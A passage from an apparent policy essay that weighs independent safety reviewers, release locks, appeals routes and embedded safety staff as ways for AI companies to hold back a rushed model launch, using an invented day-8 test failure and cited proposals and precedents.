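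| Who controls public access to the model | The reviewer | Microsoft's unapproved trial in India | Weak, from one case |
| Who pays and can dismiss the reviewer | Someone other than the company | The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat | Strong on pay and selection together, weak on dismissal |
| Where a disagreement goes | Above the launch team, within days | Challenger, compared with Starliner's return | Weak to moderate |

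No leading AI company is known to let its evaluators choose the launch date, but two proposals would at least make a rushed launch visible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting biological and chemical tests, asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before deployment, and gives full credit only if they include at least a rough figure. The invented company would have to report seven days with the final model and two with its most worrying result. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and to commit in advance to what they must finish before taking the next step. They acknowledge that neither number measures safety, since a long review can be a bad one.

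A company that is always in a hurry may cut safety work even without a particular deadline. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Navy dropped safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to get it back into service sooner. The submarine sank in 1968, but investigators never established why, so the case is suggestive at best.

Requiring a signature doesn't guarantee that the signer will ever refuse. Many financial firms send major software changes to a change advisory board for approval. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review which found that these boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and that some rejected none in 2019. A board can be useful and still approve most changes if teams only bring it changes that are ready, but a board that rejects nothing all year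 is harder to defend.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies have reversed the burden of proof, as NASA did, so that people who urge caution have to prove their case. They want fresh evidence of safety for each more capable model, because a predecessor's clean record doesn't prove anything about its successor. Their evidence comes from Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that such cases can't show how often a reversed burden of proof ends in disaster.

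In the invented case, neither side can prove anything by day 10. Safety cases would put the burden of proof on the launch team, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a recommendation to make them a key input to deployment decisions. But companies have different standards for acceptable risk, and a company can change its own. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, changed the assumptions in its model after a stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. Kroll and colleagues report that the bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after selling bonds at a loss.

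A company can prevent this by agreeing on the limit before it has a result to argue about. Google does this for the reliability of its online services. Its *Example Error Budget Policy* describes a service with a target of handling 99.9% of requests correctly. If the service gets a million requests in four weeks, its "error budget" is 1,000 failures. When a team has used up its budget, it is supposed to stop adding features and work on stability. According to a 2015 article from the computing association USENIX, the product team and the reliability engineers set the budget together each quarter, so they don't have to negotiate over every launch.

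According to Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google, leaders can usually override the budget, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards. They also doubt that the budget takes the politics out of launches, since the politics move to the meeting where people set the budget. That is still an improvement, because nobody in that meeting has a launch the next morning. The invented company could likewise have agreed in advance that any unexplained bypass of its power-grid safeguards would hold a launch until someone explained it, which would have left little to discuss on day 8.

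Microsoft's trial in India is the reason to back up a signature with a technical lock. For models that a company uses internally, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a single "Internal Deployment Team" that would both run the tests and set up the access and restrictions, under a separate oversight board. Nobody has published a trial of this arrangement. A lock could delay an urgent security fix, so the company would need a second person who could open it.

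The release lock should apply whenever the public gets a new set of weights, whatever the launch team calls it. According to a chapter of Google's book on running online services, published by O'Reilly, when another department reviews developers' launches, the developers respond with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips", in which they switch on a feature they have already installed. An AI company could similarly call a new model an update.

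Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing any claim of independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They propose paying supervisors from a pool that all the participating companies fund, and giving the power to stop a release to someone who doesn't report to the chief executive and whom the company can't dismiss. The Gujarat experiment supports paying supervisors from a shared pool. The EU code is less strict. A company can comply by giving responsibility for monitoring risk to an executive who doesn't run research or product development, even if that executive works for the chief executive.

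**Appeals.** Barkett and colleagues want companies to answer safety objections in writing and to escalate them through a route that bypasses the managers under pressure to ship. Rosenbacke and colleagues add a time limit for each step as an appeal moves from a named senior person to the board and then to an independent body. If each step took two days, an appeal that began on day 8 would end on day 14, four days after the scheduled launch on day 10. They would therefore also allow a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. A four-day stop starting on day 10 would last until the testers had their answer. Their proposal is untested, and three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

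### The case against separation

The people who built a model usually know best which odd results matter. On day 8, an engineer who had trained the hypothetical model might recognise within an hour that the failure came from a known fault in the test software, while an outsider would take six days to find it. Barkett and colleagues, who favour independent oversight, concede that expertise builds up inside the companies and that outsiders fall further behind every year. A reviewer who knows less will raise more false alarms and miss more real failures.

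Research on ordinary software does not support separation. *Streamlining change approval*, from DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, reports that approval by people outside the team slowed delivery and found no evidence that it reduced failed changes. The book *Accelerate* (2018), as quoted by Team Topologies, found the same pattern. These findings are correlations, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to require outside approval. A failed software change also usually causes an outage that engineers can reverse, but a company can't take back weapon instructions its model has already given someone.

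Even so, supporters of separation can't dismiss these findings, because they concern the same kind of decision under the same kind of commercial pressure. The most useful evidence is in Forrester's *The New Change Management*, where good change management was associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board regardless of risk was not. A reviewer who has to approve hundreds of harmless updates will probably stop reading them. An AI company would do better to require sign-off only for models with substantially new abilities.

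A separate reviewer can also make the launch team careless. Suppose a launch team working alone catches 80% of serious failures, and an independent reviewer would catch half of those it misses. Together they catch 90%. If the launch team relaxes because someone else is checking and catches only 50%, the total falls to 75%, which is worse than having no reviewer. In this example, the reviewer helps only if the launch team still catches more than 60%. Nobody has measured these rates at an AI company. The EU code tries to limit the problem by keeping the executives who run research and products responsible for managing the risk, while someone else monitors them.

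Reviewers with a veto may use it too often, because people will blame them for a disaster but not for the benefits that a delay postpones. They may also use it too rarely. Suppose suspicions like the one on day 8 turn out to be right four times in ten, a four-day delay costs $10 million, and releasing a faulty model costs $100 million. Halting ten launches would cost $100 million and prevent $400 million of harm, so the reviewer should halt all ten. But six of the halts would be false alarms, and few reviewers could keep their colleagues' trust after so many. If a launch instead requires the reviewer's approval, the reviewer doesn't have to predict whether the model is faulty.

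Regulators with far more power have hesitated too. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. They would judge a supervisor by how many decisions changed after it challenged them, because a supervisor that orders few halts may be timid or may have done good work earlier.

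The last objection is that a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment. The strength of this objection depends on how long the halt lasts. If major releases come about every 110 days, or 79 working days, moving the invented launch from day 10 to day 14 takes up 5% of the gap, and moving it to day 23 takes up 16%. A company with a lead of a few months would still be ahead after either delay. The objection is much stronger against a halt with no end date, or a reviewer who delays every release. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops should take effect only once an agreed number of companies have signed up. This would protect the first company to sign, but it would also let every company wait for the others.

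### Safety staff inside the development team

A company could put safety staff in the teams that build the model instead of separating the reviewers. These staff would see the model throughout training and could change it while changes were still easy to make. In the invented case, even a fully independent reviewer has only bad options by day 8, but safety staff on the building team might have noticed the failure in an earlier snapshot, before the company had announced a date.

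Google's reliability work is the best precedent. TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* describes how the company avoids a "hard boundary" between the engineers who write software and those who run it, so that each group has reasons to understand the other's work. It adds that an error budget can work without a separate reliability team, as long as the developers and product owners have the discipline to stop when it is used up.

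That condition is easier to meet for outages than for catastrophic misuse. Google loses customers when its services fail, and it can count the failures within weeks. If someone misuses a model to attack a power grid, most of the harm falls on strangers, and a company can't wait for a few such attacks to use up an error budget. Kroll and colleagues similarly think that a firm may bind itself when safety serves its long-term interests, but that the constraint has to come from outside when safety conflicts with those interests.

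Supporters of embedding can reply that formal independence often produces weak criticism. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member playing devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't sincere or the others saw it as a formality. A launch team may discount an official reviewer in the same way, but listen to a colleague who helped build the model and is obviously worried. This is a good argument for having such colleagues, but they may not stay worried. They often answer to the launch team's manager, and may get used to warning signs, as the shuttle engineers did. If they do object, someone still needs the power to act on the objection.

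A good safety culture would help under either arrangement, but it is difficult to measure from outside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one company 75% for risk culture because its published framework describes interviewing engineers for early warning signs. The interviews are a sensible idea, but the score rewards the company for describing them. The EU code's suggestions come closer to measuring practice, and include anonymous surveys on whether staff are comfortable raising concerns and checks on whether anyone uses the reporting channels. Even good survey results wouldn't show what the company would do on day 10. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something managers can install, and argue that the organisation needs to have decided beforehand that a certain kind of concern will be decisive.

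Companies can also embed outsiders, as Anthropic has done with METR. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers start now, covering at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and the models' alignment. They want both sides to agree in advance on terms that protect the evaluators' access and independence, and companies to be accountable for responding to the findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) is more sceptical, because the arrangement still depends on the company's goodwill and the company controls the terms. Embedded outsiders would probably have understood the day 8 failure sooner than visitors with a week's access, but they could not have stopped the launch unless their contract let them hold it.

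A company could combine embedding with separation by putting most of its safety staff in the development teams, where they are likely to find failures early, and requiring a signature from someone outside those teams. That person would need enough technical help to understand the findings, and the embedded staff would need a way to reach the signer without going through the launch team. The drawback is that the company would need a second group of experts, when few people have the skills and the development teams want to hire them too.
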